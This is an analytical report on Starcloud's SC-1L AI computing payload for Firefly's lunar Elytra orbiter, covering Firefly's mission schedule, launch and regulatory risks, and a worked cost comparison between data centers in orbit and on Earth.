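A lander failure on Mission 2 could hurt SC-1L more than a lander failure on its own flight. SC-1L doesn't need the lander, but it would have to wait while Firefly found the cause and fixed it, because NASA probably wouldn't want to send six more payloads to the Moon on the same type of lander before then.

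### How have other CLPS missions done?

The table compares the dates in NASA's original contracts with what happened on the first four CLPS missions to launch. The contract dates are for delivery to the Moon, which can come more than six weeks after launch.

| Mission | Original date | Actual launch | Outcome | Reached lunar orbit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peregrine, Astrobotic | July 2021 | 8 January 2024 | Propellant leak, no landing attempt | No |
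| Odysseus, Intuitive Machines | July 2021 | 15 February 2024 | Landed and tipped over, worked for about a week | Yes |
| Blue Ghost Mission 1, Firefly | 2023 | 15 January 2025 | Landed upright and completed its mission | Yes |
| Athena, Intuitive Machines | December 2022 | 26 February 2025 | Landed on its side, mission over the next day | Yes |

Only one of the four missions was a complete success, but three of the spacecraft reached lunar orbit, which matters more for SC-1L. Two of those three later fell over on the Moon's surface, a failure that would not affect an orbiter. Peregrine never got to the Moon, but several of its instruments still ran for days in space.

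Four missions are too few to give a useful estimate of Elytra's chances of reaching lunar orbit. Three of the four succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The missions also differed in their builders, engines and routes, and none used a separate orbiter to carry the lander. The table shows only that a small company can reach lunar orbit and that an attempt can fail.

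The evidence of delays is somewhat stronger. Griffin-1, the lander carrying HPE's computer, was due in late 2023. It was still on its way to environmental testing in June 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *Astrobotic showcases Griffin-1 lander ahead of environmental testing in California* (2026), and hadn't launched by mid-November. With Griffin-1 and Blue Ghost Mission 2 included, all six missions have been late. If the six missions were independent draws from the same population, the true share of late missions would be at least 54%, again with 95% confidence.

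The six missions' delays aren't really independent. Most of these companies were building their first lander, and several worked through the pandemic. Firefly has more experience now, so Mission 3 should slip by less than Peregrine's two and a half years. On the other hand, the six exclude companies that never launched. OrbitBeyond gave up its contract within months, and Masten Space Systems went bankrupt in 2022.

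### Is Firefly taking on too much?

Jason Kim, Firefly's chief executive, said in November that the company had "five Moon missions running in parallel", according to Jspace News' *Firefly Aerospace's third-quarter revenue more than triples* (2026). Three of them could launch in 2028.

| Mission | Earliest launch | Spacecraft to build | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Ghost Mission 2, far side | 2027 | Lander and Elytra | About $112 million |
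| Blue Ghost Mission 3, with SC-1L | 2028 | Lander and Elytra | $179 million |
| Near-side delivery | 2028 | Lander | $144 million |
| MoonFall | 2028 | Elytra | $75 million |
| Blue Ghost Mission 4, south pole | 2029 | Lander and Elytra | $176.7 million |

NASA's MoonFall mission will send four drones to survey the terrain at the Moon's south pole before astronauts arrive. Comoglio (2026) reported in *Firefly Aerospace Completes Elytra PDR for NASA MoonFall* that the Elytra spacecraft had passed its preliminary design review less than four months after Firefly won the contract. This review checks that a basic design can meet its requirements before engineers work out the details.

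Firefly has promised to design, build and test the near-side mission in about two years, half the time it needed for Mission 1. It plans to reuse the existing lander design with small improvements. Firefly Aerospace (2026) announced in August that the mission will also carry a commercial payload with a small radioactive heater from Zeno Power.

Mission 4 is further along than MoonFall. In late October it passed its critical design review, usually the last check before full production (GeekRadar, *Blue Ghost’s south pole mission needs sunlight to study lunar darkness*, 2026). Its launch is still more than two years away, which suggests how long production and testing take even for a company that has landed on the Moon.

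The five missions need four landers and four Elytras. Firefly's new cleanroom, a hall with filtered air for assembling spacecraft, can hold up to 12 vehicles at once, so floor space shouldn't be a problem. AirPro News' *Firefly Aerospace Expands Cleanroom Capacity in Cedar Park Texas* (2026) reports that the cleanroom quadruples the company's production capacity. Experienced engineers and test equipment are more likely to be in short supply. The four Elytras are also much alike, so a faulty valve on one could delay the others.

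Building similar spacecraft one after another also helps Firefly, because technicians get faster and the company can borrow a spare part from a later vehicle. But Firefly may have to choose which of its three 2028 missions to finish first, and SC-1L's is the most complicated because it needs two spacecraft.

Money looks like a smaller risk. Firefly had $534.7 million in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and used $85.3 million in the third quarter. At that rate, its reserves would last until about spring 2028. It also has an unused credit line, and it has since signed engine agreements worth about $1.3 billion in cash and shares, according to Jspace News.

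### The rocket

Firefly hasn't yet named the rocket for Mission 3. The Falcon 9, which carried Mission 1, is reportedly due to retire in 2028, so a delay could force Firefly to change rockets. Engineers would then have to repeat some of the analysis and perhaps some tests, because rockets vary in how they shake their cargo.

Firefly could instead use its own Eclipse, but it is still developing that rocket and lists its completion among the risks to its business. In August, the company moved the first flight of an upgraded version of its smaller Alpha rocket to the last quarter of 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *Firefly Aerospace pushes debut of Alpha Block 2 rocket* (2026). Three months later, Griffith's *Firefly Aerospace Grows Q3 Revenue 259%* (2026) reported that the flight had slipped to 2027. Alpha is too small to launch SC-1L's mission, but its delays are a reason for caution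 about Eclipse, which is a larger and newer project. Flying on one of Eclipse's first launches would add a serious risk that Starcloud can't control.

### Who has to approve the payload?

Several US agencies each regulate part of the mission, and Firefly and the launch company are responsible for most of the paperwork.

| Approval | Responsible agency | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Launch license | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Safety of people and property during the launch |
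| Payload review | FAA, after consulting other agencies | Public safety, national security, foreign policy and treaty obligations |
| Radio license | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Elytra's transmissions and its plan to avoid creating debris |
| Remote-sensing license, if needed | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Cameras that can photograph Earth's surface |
| Export license, if needed | Commerce Department or State Department | Sharing controlled technology with foreign partners |

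The payload review concerns SC-1L most directly. The FAA asks whether launching an object would endanger anyone or conflict with US interests, and it can approve a payload separately from the rocket. It first cleared a private company's mission to the Moon in 2016, although the company, Moon Express, never flew. A computer with no engine, explosives or radioactive material shouldn't raise many questions. Zeno's heater will probably need a closer look because it contains radioactive americium.

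SC-1L may not need its own radio license. Starcloud-1 needed one because it transmits directly to Earth, but SC-1L will use Elytra's radio. If Starcloud added a transmitter to SC-1L, it would have to apply to the FCC or arrange for Firefly to include the transmitter in Elytra's license.

NOAA's licensing rules generally exempt cameras used only for navigation, which should cover much of what Solux does. Tracking other spacecraft is less clearly exempt, and Ocula's telescopes could photograph Earth if Elytra turned toward it. If a license is required, Firefly would need it for its own services even without SC-1L on board.

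The US restricts exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Under Commerce Department rules, launching a chip into space from the United States doesn't count as exporting it, though sending the spacecraft abroad for launch would. Firefly may need permission to share some technical details with QASCOM, an Italian company.

Neither Firefly nor Starcloud has announced any of these approvals for SC-1L. They still have time, because the earliest launch date is more than a year away and the FAA normally has 180 days to decide on a complete launch application. A late change to the payload, such as a new transmitter, could force them to reopen a review.

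## What would a success show about data centers in space?

If SC-1L works, it will show that AI hardware can survive and do useful work in lunar orbit, but very little about whether data centers in space make economic sense. That depends mostly on launch prices and the satellites' weight and lifespan. By Starcloud's own figures, orbit becomes cheaper than the ground once launch prices fall to between about $170 and $900 per kilogram, depending mainly on how long the equipment on the ground stays in use. A Falcon 9 launch costs roughly $4,000 per kilogram at list price.

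### Why put a data center in orbit?

The argument starts with the difficulty of getting electricity and local consent on Earth. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that permits for a new 100-megawatt energy project can take five to ten years, particularly in North America. Payload's *Starcloud Announces $250M Series A Extension* cites a Gallup poll in which about 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their area. A satellite needs a license, but it doesn't need land, a grid connection or the consent of neighbors.

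A data center in orbit also gets more sunlight. Its orbit can follow the line between day and night, and Johnston says a solar panel there produces eight times as much energy as the same panel on Earth. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, so a factor of eight implies an average of 170 on the ground, counting nights and clouds, which is reasonable for a temperate country. A good desert site averages about 250, so a panel in orbit would receive between five and six times as much sunlight as one there.

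Third, Johnston argues that a satellite does not need much of the equipment in a data center on Earth, such as chillers, cooling towers and backup power. He told McKinsey that this could bring infrastructure costs, excluding chips, below $5 million per megawatt, compared with $12 million to $15 million in the United States.

SpaceX makes a similar case in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply to critics of its own satellite plan. The reply describes a system "harnessing abundant solar energy and radiative cooling" to meet demand for AI.

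Johnston also argues that the gap will widen, because data centers on Earth will cost more as the easy sites are used up, while mass production will make satellites cheaper. He expects at least half of all new computing capacity to go to space within five to ten years. His claim about rising costs on Earth seems sound for places where the grid is already full. His claim about satellites depends on rockets being plentiful, and for now they are scarce.

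### What do the skeptics object to?

Amazon, which has its own satellite business, asked US regulators to reject SpaceX's plan and called it "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan". The Information reports that many people in the data center industry are skeptical of the technology. Johnston himself told McKinsey that orbital data centers are generally more expensive today than those on Earth, largely because of launch costs.

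On launch costs, he replies that critics often use Falcon 9 prices, although the whole plan depends on Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket. He told Sequoia that Starcloud is "a terrible business" if launch costs don't come down. Both sides therefore agree that the plan depends on launch costs but disagree about how far those costs will fall.

Johnston says the radiator problem is "pretty easily solvable". The physics is undisputed, but the size is a challenge. At the temperature assumed earlier for SC-1L, a 200-kilowatt satellite would need about 370 square meters of radiator, or half that if both sides of the panel could radiate. A tennis court covers about 260 square meters. Starcloud has not yet flown its folding radiator.

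The question of repairs is harder to answer. Starcloud plans no robotic maintenance for its first few generations of satellites. It will include spare parts for critical systems, fit more solar panels than it needs at first, and route work around anything that breaks. Johnston points out that large operators on Earth also route around failures. But on Earth a technician can later fix a loose cable or a dead power supply and get an expensive GPU working again. Chips in orbit could therefore lose more working time than chips on Earth even if they failed at the same rate. If 5% of a satellite's chips stopped working each year, with no repairs, 23% would be out of use after five years, and on average about 12% over the whole period.

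Johnston considers chip failures the most important problem that few people discuss. He says a failure rate 10% higher than on Earth would wipe out the savings on energy. This is plausible if he means losing an extra 10% of the chips. An H100 that costs $25,000 and uses 0.7 kilowatts costs about $36,000 per kilowatt. A tenth of that is about $3,600, slightly more than the cost of supplying one kilowatt for five years at the 8 cents per kilowatt-hour he uses for comparison.

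Chips also lose value while they wait in a warehouse for a rocket. If a GPU has a useful life of five years, a six-month delay, like that of Starcloud's first satellite, wastes a tenth of its value.

The link to Earth that an orbital data center needs depends on its job. For a chatbot, Johnston expects a delay of less than 50 milliseconds, the same as through SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, and says people rarely notice delays below about 200 milliseconds. Many satellites already communicate with each other by laser. In its early pitch on Y Combinator, Starcloud also promised that orbital data centers would let people "continue training ever larger models", but Johnston now says that by the time anyone could assemble a 300-megawatt structure in space, the largest data center on Earth would probably use three gigawatts. Dropping large-scale training makes the plan more believable, but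 it also means that the largest data centers would remain on Earth.

### What does a kilowatt cost in orbit?

The cost of launching computing power is simple to estimate:

launch cost per kilowatt-year = price per kilogram × kilograms per kilowatt ÷ years of use

At three tons and 200 kilowatts, Starcloud-3 would weigh 15 kg per kilowatt. Johnston expects a satellite to last five or six years, and puts the break-even launch price at around $500 per kilogram. Over five years, this gives

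$500 × 15 ÷ 5 = $1,500 per kilowatt-year.

A kilowatt running all year on Earth uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents each, the electricity costs

8,760 × $0.08 = about $700 per kilowatt-year.

So at Starcloud's break-even price, launch alone costs twice as much as the electricity it replaces. The table shows the same calculation for other prices. The lowest is from Google's paper on Project Suncatcher, in which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that launch could cost $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s, which would make it roughly comparable to what data centers on Earth pay for energy.

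| Launch price per kg | Launch cost per kilowatt | Per kilowatt-year | Per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000, roughly a Falcon 9 | $60,000 | $12,000 | $1.37 |
| $1,000, Starcloud's break-even if land gets much dearer | $15,000 | $3,000 | 34 cents |
| $500, Starcloud's usual break-even | $7,500 | $1,500 | 17 cents |
| $200, Google's projection | $3,000 | $600 | 7 cents |

Google's figure fits the calculation well. Starcloud's needs help from the infrastructure savings. Here are the costs for one kilowatt over five years, using the figures Johnston gave McKinsey and leaving out the chips, which both sides have to buy:

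| | Orbit, at $500 per kg | Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | $7,500 | None |
| Infrastructure | $5,000 | $12,000–15,000 |
| Electricity | None | $3,500 |
| Total | $12,500 | $15,500–18,500 |

Orbit is cheaper by this count, and would stay cheaper up to a launch price of $700 to $900 per kilogram. But the table leaves out the value a data center on Earth still has after five years. Its owner replaces the old chips and keeps using the building, transformers and cooling equipment, whereas a satellite burns up in the atmosphere with everything on board.

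If the infrastructure on Earth lasts 15 years, only a third of its cost belongs to the five-year period, and the total for Earth falls to between $7,500 and $8,500. For the satellite to match that, launch would have to cost no more than about $170 to $230 per kilogram, close to Google's figure. Interest helps the satellite somewhat, because a long-lived building ties up its owner's money for longer. With capital at 10% a year, the break-even launch price rises to between $240 and $340 per kilogram.

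A longer working life would also help. Johnston suggests that satellites might run for more than six years, since their energy is free once they are in orbit. If they lasted ten, the break-even without interest would rise to between $670 and $800. But the chips would be badly out of date by then, and a good share of them might have failed.

Launch cost is weight multiplied by the price per kilogram, so weight matters as much as price. Forethought independently estimates that radiators like those on the International Space Station weigh 77 kg per kilowatt. Even at $200 per kilogram, launching the radiator alone would cost $15,400 per kilowatt, making data centers in orbit far more expensive than those on the ground. Forethought's lightweight panels, at three to six kilograms per kilowatt, could fit within Starcloud's 15 kilograms per kilowatt. Starcloud's target is therefore believable only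 if large, light radiators work.

The result depends mainly on launch price, because it has to fall by a factor of roughly five to twenty-five from today's level, while most other inputs might change by a factor of two or three. Below about $500 per kilogram, the lifetimes of the satellite and of the building on Earth become just as important. The comparison should also use the price that Starcloud would pay, which may be well above what a launch costs SpaceX. Johnston calls SpaceX's position in launch "one of the most entrenched monopolies of all time" and expects SpaceX to have lower costs than Starcloud. SpaceX might pass on some of the savings from Starship to a competitor, but it has no obvious reason to pass on all of them.

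Starcloud's own prices are much more ambitious than this calculation. A customer paying 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price in Starcloud's agreement with Crusoe, would pay about $1,300 per kilowatt over five years. That is roughly a quarter of the $5,000 Johnston gives as the upper limit for infrastructure, before launch costs. To avoid a loss, Starcloud would have to build and launch a satellite for a small fraction of the costs in the table. Johnston told Sequoia that the 3-cent price came from a letter of intent, which usually isn't binding, and that the full cost of energy will eventually be "much lower than half a cent". At half a cent, the income over five years would be $219 per kilowatt, so launch would have to cost less than $15 per kilogram even if the satellites were free.

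### Where does the industry stand in December 2026?

On 25 November 2026, the US communications regulator, the FCC, approved up to one million SpaceX satellites called Starmind. Riley (2026) reports in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* that the agency called this the country's first authorization for a constellation of data centers in space. The satellites will mostly communicate by laser, partly through the Starlink network.

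SpaceX asked to fly as high as 2,000 km, and the FCC allowed six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 km. SpaceX must submit a final plan for limiting debris before it can launch to the four bands above 600 km. The FCC has also postponed a decision on whether old satellites may stay in disposal orbits.

The license also has deadlines: one satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040. According to Riley, missing any of them would void the license. If SpaceX had only the required 500,000 satellites at the 2038 deadline, it would have to add about 680 a day for the next two years. Starcloud expects 50 of its own satellites to fit on a Starship. At 50 Starminds per Starship, SpaceX would need about 14 launches a day.

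Heffernan's *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026) gives an average of 175 kilowatts of computing per satellite, or 175 gigawatts for the full constellation. Data centers worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts, so Starmind would have about three times as much power. These figures describe what SpaceX may build. The FCC rejected petitions from Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, but Heffernan reports that it considers commercial viability outside its remit, so its approval isn't evidence that the satellites would make money.

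Six days after the approval, Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, the computer it designed with SpaceX for these satellites. It holds 72 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. It is a third of the size and weight of the equivalent rack on Earth, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Nvidia supplies only the computer. Its partners provide the spacecraft, solar panels, cooling, communications and launch, so they are responsible for the hardest parts of an orbital data center, including the radiators.

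Kyber Galaxy makes the weight targets look more realistic. Nvidia hasn't published its power use, but Heffernan's figures for Nvidia's data centers on Earth imply about 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 180 kilowatts for all 72. The computer weighs about half a ton, so it would take up less than 3 kg of Starcloud's target of 15 kg per kilowatt. Musk has said that the first Starmind model could reach orbit as early as the third quarter of 2027. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) adds that other companies' spacecraft could carry the computer too.

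The most relevant news for costs came two weeks earlier, on 14 November, when SpaceX caught a Starship returning from orbit for the first time (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*). Johnston says a launch company can't come close to competing on cost without a reusable upper stage, the part of the rocket that reaches orbit. Catching one is a big step toward reusing it, but SpaceX still has to show that it can fly the same stage again quickly and without expensive repairs.

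Other companies want to reduce their dependence on SpaceX. Google has ordered a launch for Suncatcher on New Glenn, a large rocket from Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). In his Sequoia interview, Johnston had dismissed Google's effort as another company's demonstration and said it was "not moving particularly aggressively", a view that is harder to maintain after this order. Blue Origin has also applied to launch up to 51,600 data center satellites of its own. Cowboy Space is developing a rocket specifically for its orbital data centers, with a first flight planned for late 2028 (Wall, 2026, *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers*).

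### Sixteen kilowatts and 20 gigawatts

Starcloud's next satellites are tiny relative to its plans. Dina compares the 16 kilowatts booked for 2027 with a target of 20 gigawatts, which is 1.25 million times as much.

The 16 kilowatts is the combined power of two Starcloud-2 satellites, at 8 kilowatts each. *Starcloud Added a $250 Million Series A Extension* (2026), an article on the investment site HedgeCo.Net, cites TechCrunch for the satellites' size and launch date. TechCrunch interviewed Johnston about the August funding. Johnston also told Sequoia that the next satellite would have around eight kilowatts, so the power figure is well supported, though it comes from Starcloud. The 20 gigawatts is Starcloud's rounded total for its proposed 88,000 satellites.

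It is less certain that the flights are "booked". In HedgeCo's account of the TechCrunch story, the satellites are "aimed at" shared flights in 2027, which could mean a signed launch contract or only a plan. According to Payload, SpaceX has paused new bookings for shared flights as it prepares to retire the Falcon 9. Starcloud is in a better position than many competitors if it already has its places, but otherwise even the 16 kilowatts could be late.

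The ratio of 1 to 1.25 million compares next year's test satellites with a complete constellation, so it is a poor guide to whether the plan is feasible. A single Starship carrying 50 Starcloud-3 satellites would add 10 megawatts, over 600 times as much as both Starcloud-2s combined. The bigger difficulty is the number of launches. Starcloud would need 1,760 full Starships to launch all 88,000 satellites and, because each satellite would last five years, almost one Starship a day after that to replace them. As of August, Starcloud was still raising money to secure future launches.

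### What could SC-1L test?

| Question | Would SC-1L help? | What would be a better test? |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI chips work beyond Earth's magnetic field? | Yes, for a few chips | None for lunar missions |
| Can the computer recover from faults by itself? | Yes | Months of steady work on Starcloud-2 |
| Do chips fail more often than on Earth? | Barely | Dozens of chips over several years |
| Do large, light radiators work? | No, it needs only a small one | Starcloud-2, then Starcloud-3 |
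| Can satellites share work by laser? | No, it is a single computer using Elytra's radio | Several satellites flying together |
| Can a factory build satellites cheaply? | No, it is a one-off | The first hundred Starcloud-3s |
| Is a kilowatt cheaper in orbit? | No | Regular Starship flights at known prices |

The results in the first two rows would be worth having. A payload that starts up after a rocket launch and weeks of travel, survives the radiation belts and then recovers from computer crashes on its own behind the Moon would be good evidence that Starcloud can build robust hardware. The radiation results could also be useful close to Earth. Unlike Starcloud-1, the company's planned satellites would pass near the poles on every orbit, where Earth's magnetic field gives much less protection from heavy ions. SC-1L would face those ions all the time, so chips that coped with that should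 also cope with passes near the poles. However, a satellite in the planned orbit would test this more directly and probably for less money.

SC-1L can't measure the failure rate that worries Johnston. Suppose again that 5% of GPUs fail each year. One GPU then has a 77% chance of surviving five years, or 67% if an extra 10% of chips fail over that time. Those chances are so close that one GPU's survival would hardly distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take at least 70 chips running for five years, about as many as one Kyber Galaxy holds.

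The payload may also lack the chips Starcloud wants to use in its later satellites, which are part of Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin Module. Nvidia says the module will have 25 times the computing power of an H100, according to GeekWire. The news site Payload reports that Nvidia still has to build the module and that Starcloud hopes to fly it in late 2028, so if SC-1L flies that year, it will probably have to use older chips. Results from an H100 would still help with power supplies, drives and software, but newer chips can respond differently to radiation.

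A failure would be just as hard to interpret. If Elytra broke down, Starcloud would learn nothing about computing in space. If a heavy ion destroyed the GPU, the company would have to reconsider its protection, though such particles would hit satellites near Earth less often. Overheating over the Moon's sunlit side would be even less relevant to a satellite in a dawn–dusk orbit around Earth.

SC-1L fits better with Starcloud's other business, which is processing data for spacecraft. Johnston told Sequoia that Starcloud-1 already runs work for military customers, and that if Starship were two or three years late, the company could keep going by launching small computers to serve other satellites. A lunar payload that turned camera images into useful reports would be a good advertisement for that service. It might also help Starcloud raise money for the 88,000 satellites, although it would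 not be evidence that those satellites would be profitable.

### Why not serve Earth from the Moon?

Lunar orbit has almost none of the advantages that make low Earth orbit attractive for data centers. The Moon is on average as far from the Sun as Earth is, so sunlight there is no stronger, and getting there costs much more. A spacecraft in low Earth orbit has to change its speed by roughly 4,000 meters per second to reach a low lunar orbit. With engines like Elytra's, whose exhaust leaves at about 3,000 meters per second, the ratio of starting mass to final mass is

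e^(4,000 ÷ 3,000) = 3.8.

Every kilogram that arrives at the Moon requires at least 3.8 kg in Earth orbit, including propellant. At $500 per kilogram to Earth orbit, launching one kilowatt of Starcloud-3 to the Moon would cost about $28,000, compared with $7,500 to Earth orbit, even if the engine and tanks cost nothing.

The 2.56-second round-trip delay rules out many uses. It is more than 50 times the 50 milliseconds that Johnston promises from low Earth orbit and about 13 times the delay he says people tend not to notice. A voice assistant would leave an awkward pause before every answer. An AI agent that consulted a database on Earth 100 times during a task would spend more than four minutes waiting for signals.

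Some jobs, such as summarizing a long report, could tolerate a three-second delay, and text takes up very little data. At about 32 bits per token, Elytra's 10-megabit link could send roughly 300,000 tokens per second to Earth, enough for tens of thousands of people to read at once. The link from Earth is much slower. It carries 125 kilobits, or about 4,000 tokens, per second, so a 100,000-token document would take 26 seconds to upload. Better radios or lasers could speed up uploads, but a customer who doesn't care about delay could use a cheaper computer in Earth orbit or on the ground.

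Computing in lunar orbit makes more sense for machines that are already at the Moon. Johnston is also interested in the Moon as a place to build AI satellites. He told Sequoia that robots could one day make them on the lunar surface and launch them with mass drivers, long electric tracks that would throw them into space without rockets. The Moon's weak gravity and lack of air would make such launches far easier than on Earth. But the satellites would still have to travel closer to their users, and the plan needs mines, factories and launch tracks that don't exist yet.
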